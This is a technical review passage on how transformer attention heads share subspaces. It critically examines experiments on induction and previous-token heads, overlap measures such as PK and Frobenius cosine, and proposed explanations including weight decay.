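Song and colleagues describe the match and the change in behaviour as simultaneous, and don't establish that one came first. There is reason to expect them to coincide, because the second head can use the match only if the first attends to the previous token, and that attention doesn't help with copying until the second head reads the result.

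The softmax also makes the order hard to judge from the curves. Suppose a head can attend to 50 positions, and 49 of them have equal scores. If the remaining position scores 2 points higher, it receives 13% of the attention, and if it scores 6 points higher, it receives 89%. Alignment could therefore build up for a while before the model's accuracy improves much.

One could test whether the match causes the change by starting training with the two subspaces already aligned, or by preventing them from aligning, and seeing whether the jump comes earlier or later. Song and colleagues did neither, and they acknowledge that they can't explain how the shared subspace emerges. In *What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?*, Singh and colleagues (2024) relate the timing of the transition to several smaller circuits that an induction head needs. Subspace alignment may be just one of several conditions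 for the transition.

The best evidence that the match is linked to copying comes from models that failed to learn the rule. Song and colleagues drew the repeated segments from a fixed pool. With fewer than 740 segments in the pool, the model didn't generalise well within 20,000 steps, and with small pools it memorised the segments instead. The scores developed much as before with 1,000 segments but very differently with 100, where neither head showed the attention pattern needed for copying. Training this architecture therefore does not always produce the match.

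Even so, the two heads could align because both adapt to the same token features. In Franco and colleagues' artificial one-head model, features and singular directions aligned during training, starting with the features that the head needed to respond to most strongly. A head can thus align with particular directions without another head to match. In the copying model, it would be useful to know whether the first head's write directions move towards the second head's read directions, or whether both move towards the token embeddings.

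The sharp transition may not carry over to ordinary language models. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) tracked induction heads in models with about a billion active parameters. The induction circuit reached its final size after 20–23 billion tokens in two models trained on the DCLM dataset, and after about 6 billion in a model trained on the Pile dataset.

A different change came much later in the DCLM models, when heads began to direct much of their attention to the start of the text. It was half complete at 264 billion tokens in one model and 419 billion in the other. The change was abrupt in the first model but gradual in the second and in the model trained on the Pile. Overlap between heads could rise again during this later change if many of them learn to recognise the first token. Anyone who sees overlap rise during ordinary training would therefore need to check attention patterns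 before attributing the rise to induction.

### Which tasks need induction heads

Song and colleagues next ranked the heads of pretrained models by their attention on 100 prompts, each consisting of 25 random tokens repeated once. They then disabled the top induction heads by setting their attention weights to zero, and compared the result with disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads.

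The tasks included IOI and a categorisation task, in which the prompt gives examples such as "baseball is sport" and the model has to label a new object. Each task also had a version with arbitrary symbols in place of the names or category labels. In the talk *Can LLMs solve compositional tasks?*, Zhong (2025) gave the accuracy of six unedited models. All six scored 100% on the ordinary versions. With symbols, they scored 84–100% on IOI, where guessing would give 50%, and 45–90% on categorisation, where it would give 33%.

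Disabling 50 induction heads had little effect on accuracy in the ordinary versions but lowered it in the symbolic ones much more than disabling random heads did. Song and colleagues suggest that models rely on memorised facts for ordinary prompts, but this explains IOI poorly because the correct name depends on the prompt. Redundancy is more plausible, since Wang and colleagues had found that duplicate-token heads do much the same job as induction heads in the IOI circuit. The ordinary tasks may also have been too easy for moderate damage to lower accuracy.

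More detailed measurements come from two sets of arithmetic word problems: GSM8K, a standard benchmark, and GSM8K-rand, a version in which Song and colleagues replaced names and objects with symbols and changed the numbers.

| Model | Heads disabled | Problems | Unedited accuracy | Without induction heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 50 | GSM8K | 11% | 1% | 7% |
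| Llama-2-7B | 50 | GSM8K-rand | 29% | 8% | 16% |
| Llama-2-70B | 250 | GSM8K | 59% | 1% | 50% |
| Llama-2-70B | 250 | GSM8K-rand | 87% | 10% | 76% |
| Llama-3-70B | 250 | GSM8K | 89% | 51% | 87% |
| Llama-3-70B | 250 | GSM8K-rand | 96% | 51% | 94% |

Llama-3-70B was more robust than the table suggests, because disabling its top 100 induction heads had practically no effect on either set.

These results show that the models need their induction heads for some tasks, but not that previous-token heads supply those heads with information or that the signal passes through any particular subspace.

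### One subspace for many heads

A large model has many previous-token and induction heads. Song and colleagues compared the top ten of each type and found that their strongest directions were much better aligned than those of random pairs. To explain this, they proposed the "common bridge representation hypothesis", according to which the relevant earlier heads write to one low-dimensional subspace and the relevant later heads read from it. In the ideal case, the subspace $\mathcal V$ satisfies

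$$\mathcal V = \mathrm{span}(W_{OV,j}) = \mathrm{span}(W_{QK,k}^\top)$$

for every relevant earlier head $j$ and later head $k$. They don't expect trained heads to satisfy this exactly. Their more realistic version gives each matrix a strong part that uses the shared subspace, plus weaker noise.

Alignment alone can't establish the hypothesis, because many of the head pairs they selected in GPT-2 small can't communicate. Ten previous-token heads and ten induction heads make 100 pairs, but the previous-token head is in an earlier layer in only 55 of them. The previous-token head L9H3 can't feed any of the ten induction heads, since none is in a later layer. If its write subspace matches their read subspaces, something other than communication between them must explain the match.

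Song and colleagues also tested whether the heads were interchangeable. They permuted the QK matrices among the selected induction heads and, separately, the OV matrices among the previous-token heads. In a copying test, the models still gave the correct tokens nearly the same probability. Replacing the matrices with those of random heads outside the lists lowered the probability considerably. They interpret these results as evidence that all these heads use a common subspace.

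However, the models could pass this test without a common subspace. Suppose each previous-token head sent its signal to one induction head through a separate subspace. The permutation would move the matrix that reads this subspace to another head, but the matrix would still read the same residual stream. The signal would be there as long as the new head was in a later layer than the previous-token head. Giving every induction head a copy of the same QK matrix would be a stricter test, since all but one of the separate subspaces would go unread.

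### Removing the subspace

The projection experiment tests the hypothesis by controlling which directions the heads can use:

1. Stack the QK matrices of the selected induction heads on top of one another.
2. Compute the SVD of the stacked matrix, and let the columns of $V$ be its $r$ strongest input directions. These are the directions to which the heads' keys respond most strongly in total.
3. Take the quarter of the model's heads with the highest induction scores. Replace each one's QK matrix with $W_{QK}VV^\top$ to keep only the subspace, or with $W_{QK}(I-VV^\top)$ to remove it.
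4. Show the model a random segment three times and measure how accurately it predicts the third copy.

In GPT-2 small, $r$ was 50 out of 768 dimensions, and the edit changed 36 heads. In nine other models, $r$ was about 5% of the stream's dimension, for example 200 out of 4,096 in Llama-2-7B. The edit affects only the key side of the attention score, so the queries can still use every direction.

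Removing the subspace greatly reduced copying accuracy. Keeping only the subspace caused a mild loss, even though this discarded 718 of the 768 directions in GPT-2 small. Song and colleagues report similar results for IOI, categorisation and "fuzzy copying", in which the model repeats a list of lower-case words in capitals.

Removing the directions gives more direct evidence of interaction than measuring an angle between subspaces, because it shows whether the model uses the directions on actual inputs. If previous-token heads could write along them but never did, or if the softmax cancelled whatever they wrote, removing the directions would have little effect. The edit also changes only a specific input to the later heads, rather than disabling those heads completely.

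But removing a subspace from the keys removes everything in it, including any signal from token embeddings, MLPs or heads that aren't on the list. The experiment therefore shows that the later heads depend on these directions, but not which components write to them. To test the link from previous-token heads, one could remove the subspace only from their outputs, by replacing their OV matrices with $(I-VV^\top)W_{OV}$, and leave the later heads unchanged.

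The directions may also have other functions. L9H6, one of the induction heads selected in GPT-2 small, is a name mover in the IOI circuit, so a loss of accuracy on IOI may not come from its role in induction. The SVD also favours directions that many heads read strongly, which could include those that mark the first token. Removing these could disturb the induction heads' attention even if the induction signal were intact.

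Another difficulty is that $V$ contains the strongest directions of the heads it is meant to explain, so keeping those directions should preserve much of what the heads do, and removing them should cause damage. The published comparison doesn't include a different subspace with the same number of dimensions and similar strength. The method also doesn't guarantee that the heads share the directions it finds. If ten heads each relied on five private directions, the stacked matrix would yield a 50-dimensional subspace containing all of them. Estimating the subspace from half of the induction heads and removing it from the other half would distinguish shared directions from private ones.

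In some of the models, heads share read subspaces by design. All heads in a layer of Falcon-7B use the same key matrix, and the ten selected induction heads are all in layer 5, so they read their keys from the same 64 dimensions. The 220-dimensional subspace contains all 64, and removing it leaves no information in those heads' keys. Mistral-7B shares each key matrix among four heads, so its six selected induction heads use only two key matrices, with at most 256 dimensions in total, and Song and colleagues removed a 200-dimensional subspace. GPT-2 small and Llama-2-7B don't share key matrices, so their results are better evidence that training produces a common subspace.

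### Later evidence

No one appears to have published an independent replication of the projection experiments. The closest check on the geometry is the high PK that Yamagiwa and colleagues found between previous-token and induction heads in GPT-2 small. Their two examples of previous-token heads, L4H11 and L5H6, are also the first two on Song and colleagues' list. L4H11 overlaps with many later heads, as one would expect if those heads read from a common subspace. But Yamagiwa and colleagues didn't remove the overlapping directions, so their results support the geometric part of the hypothesis but not the causal part.

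*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht et al., 2025) complicates the idea of a single subspace for induction by distinguishing heads that copy text word for word from heads that copy by meaning. Song and colleagues chose their heads using repeated random tokens, which favours the word-for-word type. Their similar results for fuzzy copying could mean that both types read from the same subspace, but changing a word to capitals is a narrow test of copying by meaning. Repeating the projection experiment on translation, where the model has to copy the meaning without the spelling, would be more informative.

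## Heads with the same role or in the same layer

Song and colleagues propose that many induction heads read from one subspace. If so, the key matrices of these heads should overlap with one another as well as with the heads that feed them. Yamagiwa and colleagues ran a similar test, checking whether heads with the same role overlap more than others. They compared matrices of the same type (QQ, KK, VV and OO) in all 10,296 pairs of GPT-2 small's heads, including the 792 pairs within a layer.

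### What same-type overlap can mean

This kind of overlap shows that heads are similar, but not that they interact. Heads in the same layer don't receive each other's output, so overlap between them can only mean that they read from the same directions or write to the same ones.

Heads in different layers can interact, but same-type overlap doesn't measure whether they do. Suppose an earlier head reads its values along direction $a$ and writes along $b$, while a later head reads its values along $a$ and writes along $c$, with $a$, $b$ and $c$ mutually perpendicular. The PK is 1 for VV, the maximum for single directions, but 0 for OV. PK also ignores signs, so OO overlap is the same whether the later head repeats the earlier head's signal or erases it by writing its negative.

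There is an indirect link to interaction, though. If two later heads have nearly the same read subspace, they must have nearly the same overlap with any earlier head. Let $S$ be the earlier head's write subspace, and let $\theta_i$ be the principal angles between the later heads' read subspaces $S'$ and $S''$. Then

$$|\mathrm{PK}(S,S')-\mathrm{PK}(S,S'')|\;\le\;\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sin\theta_i ,$$

because the difference between the two projection matrices has eigenvalues $\pm\sin\theta_i$. If all 64 angles were 5°, the two PK values could differ by at most 5.6. When several induction heads share a read subspace, an earlier head that overlaps with one of them overlaps with all of them, so a wiring diagram may show the same fact as several edges.

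### Finding heads with the same role

The average PK over all these pairs is 7.65, compared with 5.33 at random, so heads tend to be similar even when their roles differ.

To test whether a shared role adds to this, Yamagiwa and colleagues ranked all pairs by PK, separately for each type. For each class of heads in the IOI task, they counted a pair as correct if both heads belonged to that class. PR-AUC averaged 0.047 for PK, 0.038 for Procrustes similarity, 0.021 for linear CKA, 0.016 for Simple-CS and 0.013 for CS. The scores are low because correct pairs are rare. Six induction heads, for example, make only 15 of the 10,296 pairs. A random ranking would average between 0.001 and 0.002, so PK scores more than 20 times higher than chance.

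The average hides large differences between classes. This table gives the PR-AUC of PK for each one:

| Class | Pairs | QQ | KK | VV | OO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 3 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.000 | 0.002 |
| Previous-token | 45 | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.018 | 0.038 |
| Induction | 15 | 0.199 | 0.685 | 0.009 | 0.024 |
| S-inhibition | 6 | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| Name mover | 3 | 0.055 | 0.031 | 0.008 | 0.002 |
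| Backup name mover | 28 | 0.090 | 0.063 | 0.015 | 0.002 |
| Negative name mover | 1 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.009 | 0.019 |

Induction heads' keys stand out at 0.685. This score means that most pairs of induction heads rank near the top for KK, which supports the geometric part of Song and colleagues' hypothesis. It doesn't show that the heads all read from a single subspace, because a pair can rank near the top with a PK far below 64. Labeling the heads by their attention patterns also helps the score, since those patterns depend directly on the query and key matrices.

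PK leads the other measures only when the induction heads are included. Without them, its average falls to 0.017, below linear CKA at 0.023 and Procrustes similarity at 0.041.

Previous-token heads also have labels based on attention, but they are hard to identify by comparing their keys with PK. CS does much better for KK, with 0.111 against PK's 0.010. One possible reason is that these heads depend mainly on information about position. If that information occupies only a few strongly weighted directions, CS would detect the similarity and PK would dilute it.

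A second score, ROC-AUC, is the probability that a random pair from the class outranks a random pair from outside it. PK averages 0.809, compared with 0.5 for chance. ROC-AUC is less useful than PR-AUC for finding heads, although its values look more impressive. For example, S-inhibition heads score 0.964 for KK, but about 370 other pairs rank above a typical S-inhibition pair.

For some classes, ROC-AUC is below 0.5, which means that heads with the same role overlap less than most pairs do. It is 0.360 for the keys of duplicate-token heads and 0.332 for the outputs of backup name movers.

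Depth may explain part of this. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that overlap within a layer rises with depth for QQ and KK but falls for VV and OO. Late heads would therefore tend to rank high on QQ and KK and low on OO, whatever their role. The backup heads are all in the last three layers, and the duplicate-token heads are in layers 0 and 3. A fairer test would compare each pair only with other pairs from the same two layers.

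In BLOOM-560M, PK's average PR-AUC is 0.027, compared with 0.015 for Simple-CS and 0.003 for CS. Induction heads again have the highest KK score (0.140), but name movers have the highest QQ score (0.183). Induction heads therefore have similar keys in both GPT-2 small and BLOOM, although the similarity is weaker in BLOOM.

### Overlap that the architecture guarantees

In Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, the induction heads' keys also have a high PR-AUC, 0.145, but this is less informative than it seems because groups of seven heads share a key matrix. Any two heads in the same group therefore have a PK of 64 for KK, whatever the model learns. Each of the 24 layers has two such groups, with 21 pairs in each, so 1,008 pairs have a perfect score.

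Ten of the 36 pairs of induction heads are among the tied pairs, but they make up only 1% of them. The PR-AUC is still high because the calculation draws a straight line across the ties, from a precision of 1 at zero recall to a precision of 0.01 at 28% recall. The area under that line is 0.14, which is nearly the whole score.

By the same calculation, a measure based only on which heads share a key matrix averages 0.046 across all six classes. PK's published average for KK is 0.048, and linear CKA and Procrustes similarity both score 0.046. Comparisons of value matrices have the same problem, since the heads share value matrices in the same groups.

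Qwen2 doesn't share query or output matrices between heads, so QQ and OO are a better test. PK averages 0.027 for QQ and 0.006 for OO, compared with 0.007 and 0.003 for CS. In a model with shared keys and values, researchers should either leave out pairs within a group or compare each shared matrix once.

### All sixteen pairings

Four of the sixteen pairings that Yamagiwa and colleagues compared with the random baseline are same-type pairings. They measured departure from the baseline with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they become more different. The table shows where the divergence was large.

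| Earlier head's matrix | Later head's query | Later head's key | Later head's value | Later head's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | Large | Large | Small | Small |
| Key | Large | Large | Small | Small |
| Value | Small | Small | Large | Small |
| Output | Large (Q-composition) | Large (K-composition) | Large (V-composition) | Large |

A departure from the random baseline is not a sign of composition. The three composition pairings have a large departure, but so do six others, and QQ has the largest of all sixteen. Trained heads therefore also overlap for reasons other than communication.

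Heads' outputs overlap much more with what later heads read than with what earlier heads read. One would expect this asymmetry if training shapes the write subspaces of early heads partly to suit the later heads that read from them. Queries also overlap with keys, perhaps because attention often compares the same kind of information at two positions.

The KL divergence doesn't separate more overlap from less. If both distributions were normal, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ for trained heads and $\mu_0$ and $\sigma$ for random subspaces, the divergence of the first from the second would be

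$$\mathrm{KL}=\ln\frac{\sigma}{s}+\frac{s^2+(\mu-\mu_0)^2}{2\sigma^2}-\frac12 .$$

In GPT-2 small, $\sigma$ is only about 0.11. Raising every PK by 0.5 would give a KL of about 11. Keeping the average at the baseline but increasing the standard deviation to 1 would give about 40, even though half the pairs would then overlap less than random subspaces do. Judging a pairing therefore requires looking at the distribution itself as well as its distance from the baseline.

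### Query overlap within a layer

The largest departure, QQ, is also the pairing for which Xiao and colleagues found excess overlap between heads of the same layer. For a layer with $h$ heads of dimension $m$, their measure is

$$R=\frac{1}{h(h-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}\frac{\mathrm{PK}(Q_i,Q_j)}{m},$$

where $Q_i$ is the read subspace for head $i$'s queries. $R$ runs from 0 for orthogonal subspaces to 1 for identical ones.

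$R$ can be turned into a rough count of the dimensions that a layer's queries use. Add up the projection matrices of all the heads. The eigenvalues of the sum show how heavily the heads cover each direction, and their total is $hm$. Squaring this total and dividing by the sum of the squared eigenvalues gives an effective number of dimensions:

$$N=\frac{hm}{1+(h-1)R}.$$

$N$ would be $hm$ if the heads were orthogonal and $m$ if they were identical. The table applies this formula to the average $R$ that Xiao and colleagues measured for each model.

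| Model | Heads per layer | Stream dimension | $R$, random | $R$, trained | $N$, random | $N$, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 768 | 0.083 | 0.188 | 401 | 250 |
| DistilGPT-2 | 12 | 768 | 0.083 | 0.185 | 401 | 253 |
| GPT-2 medium | 16 | 1,024 | 0.063 | 0.147 | 529 | 320 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 32 | 2,048 | 0.031 | 0.100 | 1,040 | 500 |

$R$ was above its baseline in every layer of every model. In GPT-2 small, it rose from about 0.149 in the first layer to 0.234 in the last, which agrees with the trend Yamagiwa and colleagues found. DistilGPT-2 adds little independent evidence because it is a smaller model trained to imitate GPT-2.

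Xiao and colleagues suggest that $R$ may be lower in GPT-2 medium than in GPT-2 small because heads specialise more in a larger model. But the baseline is also lower in GPT-2 medium, and $R$ is about 2.3 times the baseline in both models. Llama-3.2-1B has the lowest $R$ in the table but the highest ratio of $R$ to baseline, 3.2.

They propose $R$ as a quick test for redundant heads, which one might remove without much loss. As they acknowledge, however, a few identical heads can give the same average as many that overlap partially. A layer of GPT-2 small has 66 pairs of heads. If seven or eight pairs had identical query subspaces and the rest were random, $R$ would be about 0.19, the same as if every pair had a PK of 12. Only the layer with identical pairs would contain heads whose queries read exactly the same information, and even those heads could attend to different things if their keys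 differed.

### Does weight decay make heads alike?

To explain the overlap, Xiao and colleagues offer a simplified model based on weight decay, a common training penalty on the squared size of the weights. Take two heads with query matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$, and suppose that their sum $W$ is fixed. The penalty is proportional to

$$\|W_1\|_F^2+\|W_2\|_F^2=\tfrac12\|W\|_F^2+\tfrac12\|W_1-W_2\|_F^2 .$$

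Since the first term on the right is fixed, the penalty is lowest when the two matrices are equal. For example, if the matrices were single numbers that had to add up to 2, 1 and 1 would give a penalty of 2, while 2 and 0 would give a penalty of 4.

The weak point is the assumption that the sum of the two heads' query matrices, $W_1+W_2$, is fixed. Each head computes its own attention scores and applies its own softmax, so the model never uses this sum, and nothing in training holds it constant. The sum also depends on each head's arbitrary internal coordinates. Reversing the signs of the first head's query and key matrices leaves its behaviour unchanged but turns $W_1+W_2$ into $W_2-W_1$, which is zero if the heads are identical. Xiao and colleagues call the assumption a strong idealisation and leave open how much the mechanism matters in a real transformer.

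Another result in the same paper suggests a more plausible explanation. The paper proves that when a linear classifier trains on fixed inputs with weight decay of strength $\lambda$, the part of its weights outside the span of those inputs shrinks in proportion to $e^{-\lambda t}$. The gradient of the loss is zero in that part, so only the decay changes it. The same reasoning applies to a query matrix under plain gradient descent, because each gradient update to one of its rows is a linear combination of the vectors the layer receives.

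All the heads in a layer receive the same vectors, so weight decay would pull their read subspaces into the same part of the stream. If the inputs filled only 340 of GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, and the heads read random subspaces within those 340, the average PK would be $64^2/340 \approx 12$, which is what Xiao and colleagues measured. The heads would overlap because the layer's information lies in those dimensions, and no two heads would need to be redundant.

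Real inputs vary at least slightly in every dimension, and most language models train with Adam rather than plain gradient descent, so this is at most a partial explanation. Xiao and colleagues examined only finished models. Training the same model with and without weight decay, and measuring $R$ at several points during training, would test both explanations. Telling redundancy from a shared supply of information would also require comparing the heads' subspaces with the activations those heads receive.

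### Weighting the comparison by activations

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* makes this comparison for heads in one layer of a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. It examines whether heads that attend to the same place also read and write the same information.

A head's Gram matrix is a convenient way to describe what it reads or writes. From the OV matrix, one can form

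$$G_{\text{read}}=W_{OV}^\top W_{OV},\qquad G_{\text{write}}=W_{OV}W_{OV}^\top .$$

The first contains the directions the head reads through its values and how strongly it responds to each, and the second does the same for writing. The Frobenius cosine compares the Gram matrices of two heads as if they were long vectors:

$$\cos(G,G')=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(GG')}{\|G\|_F\,\|G'\|_F}.$$

If each head's nonzero singular values are all equal, this is $\mathrm{PK}/m$. Otherwise, strong directions count for more.

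An unweighted cosine can mislead because it treats the activations as if they varied equally along every direction of the residual stream. Weighting each direction by how much the activations vary along it corrects this. One way is to replace $W_{OV}$ with $W_{OV}C^{1/2}$ in both Gram matrices, where $C$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. This multiplies the head's response to each principal component of the activations by the standard deviation along that component. It also removes directions that the head could write to but never does on the text being studied.

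The weighting can reverse a result. Suppose two heads each read two directions with equal strength, one shared and one private. The unweighted cosine is 0.5. If the variance of the activations is 100 times smaller along the shared direction than along the private ones, the weighted cosine is 0.0001. If it is 100 times larger, the weighted cosine is 0.9999.

The baseline similarity between random heads also rises when a few directions carry most of the variance, because most of what the heads pick up comes from those directions. The paper therefore compares the similarities it measures with those of random matrices weighted by the same data.

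### Previous-token heads that carry different information

In layer 1 of this model, L1H1 is the most typical previous-token head, with about 60% of its attention on the previous token. Several other heads in the layer also attend substantially to that token. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* splits the weights into pieces that can extend across all the heads of a layer. One query piece and one key piece, both used on more than 96% of tokens, interact most strongly when the query and key tokens are close together. Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them. These heads therefore share part of the computation that determines where they attend.

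With weighting, the overlap between the subspaces these heads read through their values was close to the random baseline or slightly below it, and the overlap between their write subspaces was close to the baseline or slightly above it. The read subspaces of L1H0 and L1H2 overlapped with that of L1H1 at about the random level, and those of the other heads overlapped with it much less. The paper takes this as weak evidence that the heads carry different information forward from recent tokens. If so, together they could pass on more than a single head has room for.

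The choice of comparison changes how similar L1H1 and L1H2 appear. Their unweighted OV matrices were more similar than random ones, which alone might suggest that the heads are partly redundant. With weighting, their read subspaces overlapped only about as much as random ones, and they seemed to write to quite different subspaces. The comparisons differ in more than weighting, because the cosine between whole OV matrices also depends on which input direction each head maps to which output direction. Two heads can therefore have the same read and write subspaces and still have a cosine of zero.

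The paper describes these subspaces as non-overlapping, which is a stronger claim than its measurements support. Random subspaces also overlap, so a result near the baseline means only that the heads' subspaces overlap no more than random ones do.

The result also depends on the text used for weighting, even when the model's weights stay the same. Many of the same heads attend to earlier punctuation and line breaks, using the same query piece with a different key piece that matters on 16% of tokens. When the weighting used only those tokens, the heads' read subspaces were still not very similar, but their write subspaces overlapped somewhat more than random ones.

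These findings fit the poor results for previous-token heads in GPT-2 small, where PR-AUC was 0.018 for VV and 0.038 for OO. The term "previous-token head" describes only where a head attends. Two such heads may copy different information, and a later head that depends on one may not be able to use the other instead.

### One computation spread over several heads

If heads can divide up one kind of attention, they can have separate subspaces without having separate functions. This is hard to check in a language model because nobody knows all the functions its heads perform. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (ICML 2026) avoids the problem by training transformers on artificial sequences whose structure is known exactly.

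Several independent hidden factors generate each sequence. To predict the next token, the model has to keep a separate estimate of each factor, and it stores these estimates in orthogonal subspaces of the residual stream. The study found that each factor can have its own attention head but doesn't have to. Some heads specialised in one factor, some handled a single factor jointly with other heads, and some contributed to several factors at once. The arrangement depended on the process that generated the data, the number of heads available and the course of training.

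The reason is that the model's task fixes only the sum of what the heads write. Let $P_f$ project onto the subspace for factor $f$. The attention layer's contribution to that factor at position $i$ is

$$\sum_j\Big(\sum_h A^h_{ij}\,P_f\,W^h_{OV}\Big)x_j ,$$

where $h$ runs over the heads. Any set of heads with the same total in the brackets updates the factor in the same way.

Two heads and two factors are enough to show what this means for subspace overlap. Let factor 1 lie along direction $a$ and factor 2 along $b$, with $a$ and $b$ perpendicular. Suppose the model needs to combine information from two earlier positions, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 for factor 1 and 0.2 and 0.8 for factor 2. It could do so in either of these ways:

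| | Head 1 attends to the two positions | Head 1's OV matrix | Head 2 attends to the two positions | Head 2's OV matrix | PK for VV and OO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised heads | 0.6, 0.4 | $aa^\top$ | 0.2, 0.8 | $bb^\top$ | 0 |
| Shared heads | 1, 0 | $0.6\,aa^\top+0.2\,bb^\top$ | 0, 1 | $0.4\,aa^\top+0.8\,bb^\top$ | 2 (the maximum) |

Both versions write the same vector to the residual stream, but the two heads have orthogonal subspaces in the first and identical subspaces in the second. PK shows how the heads divide the work, and not how many separate computations there are. The maximum PK in the second version also doesn't mean that one head is redundant, since each supplies information from a position the other doesn't attend to.

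Two heads could also have a PK of 0 while jointly updating a single factor. If the factor occupied two directions, one head could update the first and the other the second, and neither would complete the update alone.

The study proposes effective subspace attention, which combines the heads' attention patterns with what their OV matrices pass to a given subspace. In the example, the effective attention for factor 1 is 0.6 and 0.4 in both versions, even though neither head in the shared version has that pattern. Calculating effective subspace attention requires already knowing which subspace belongs to which factor, which is possible for artificial sequences but much harder for a language model.

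An intervention can show how the heads divide the work if the experimenter measures its effect on the estimate of each factor separately. Removing head 1 would damage only the estimate of factor 1 in the specialised version, but both estimates in the shared version. If the experimenter measured only the model's overall error, the two versions could look much the same.
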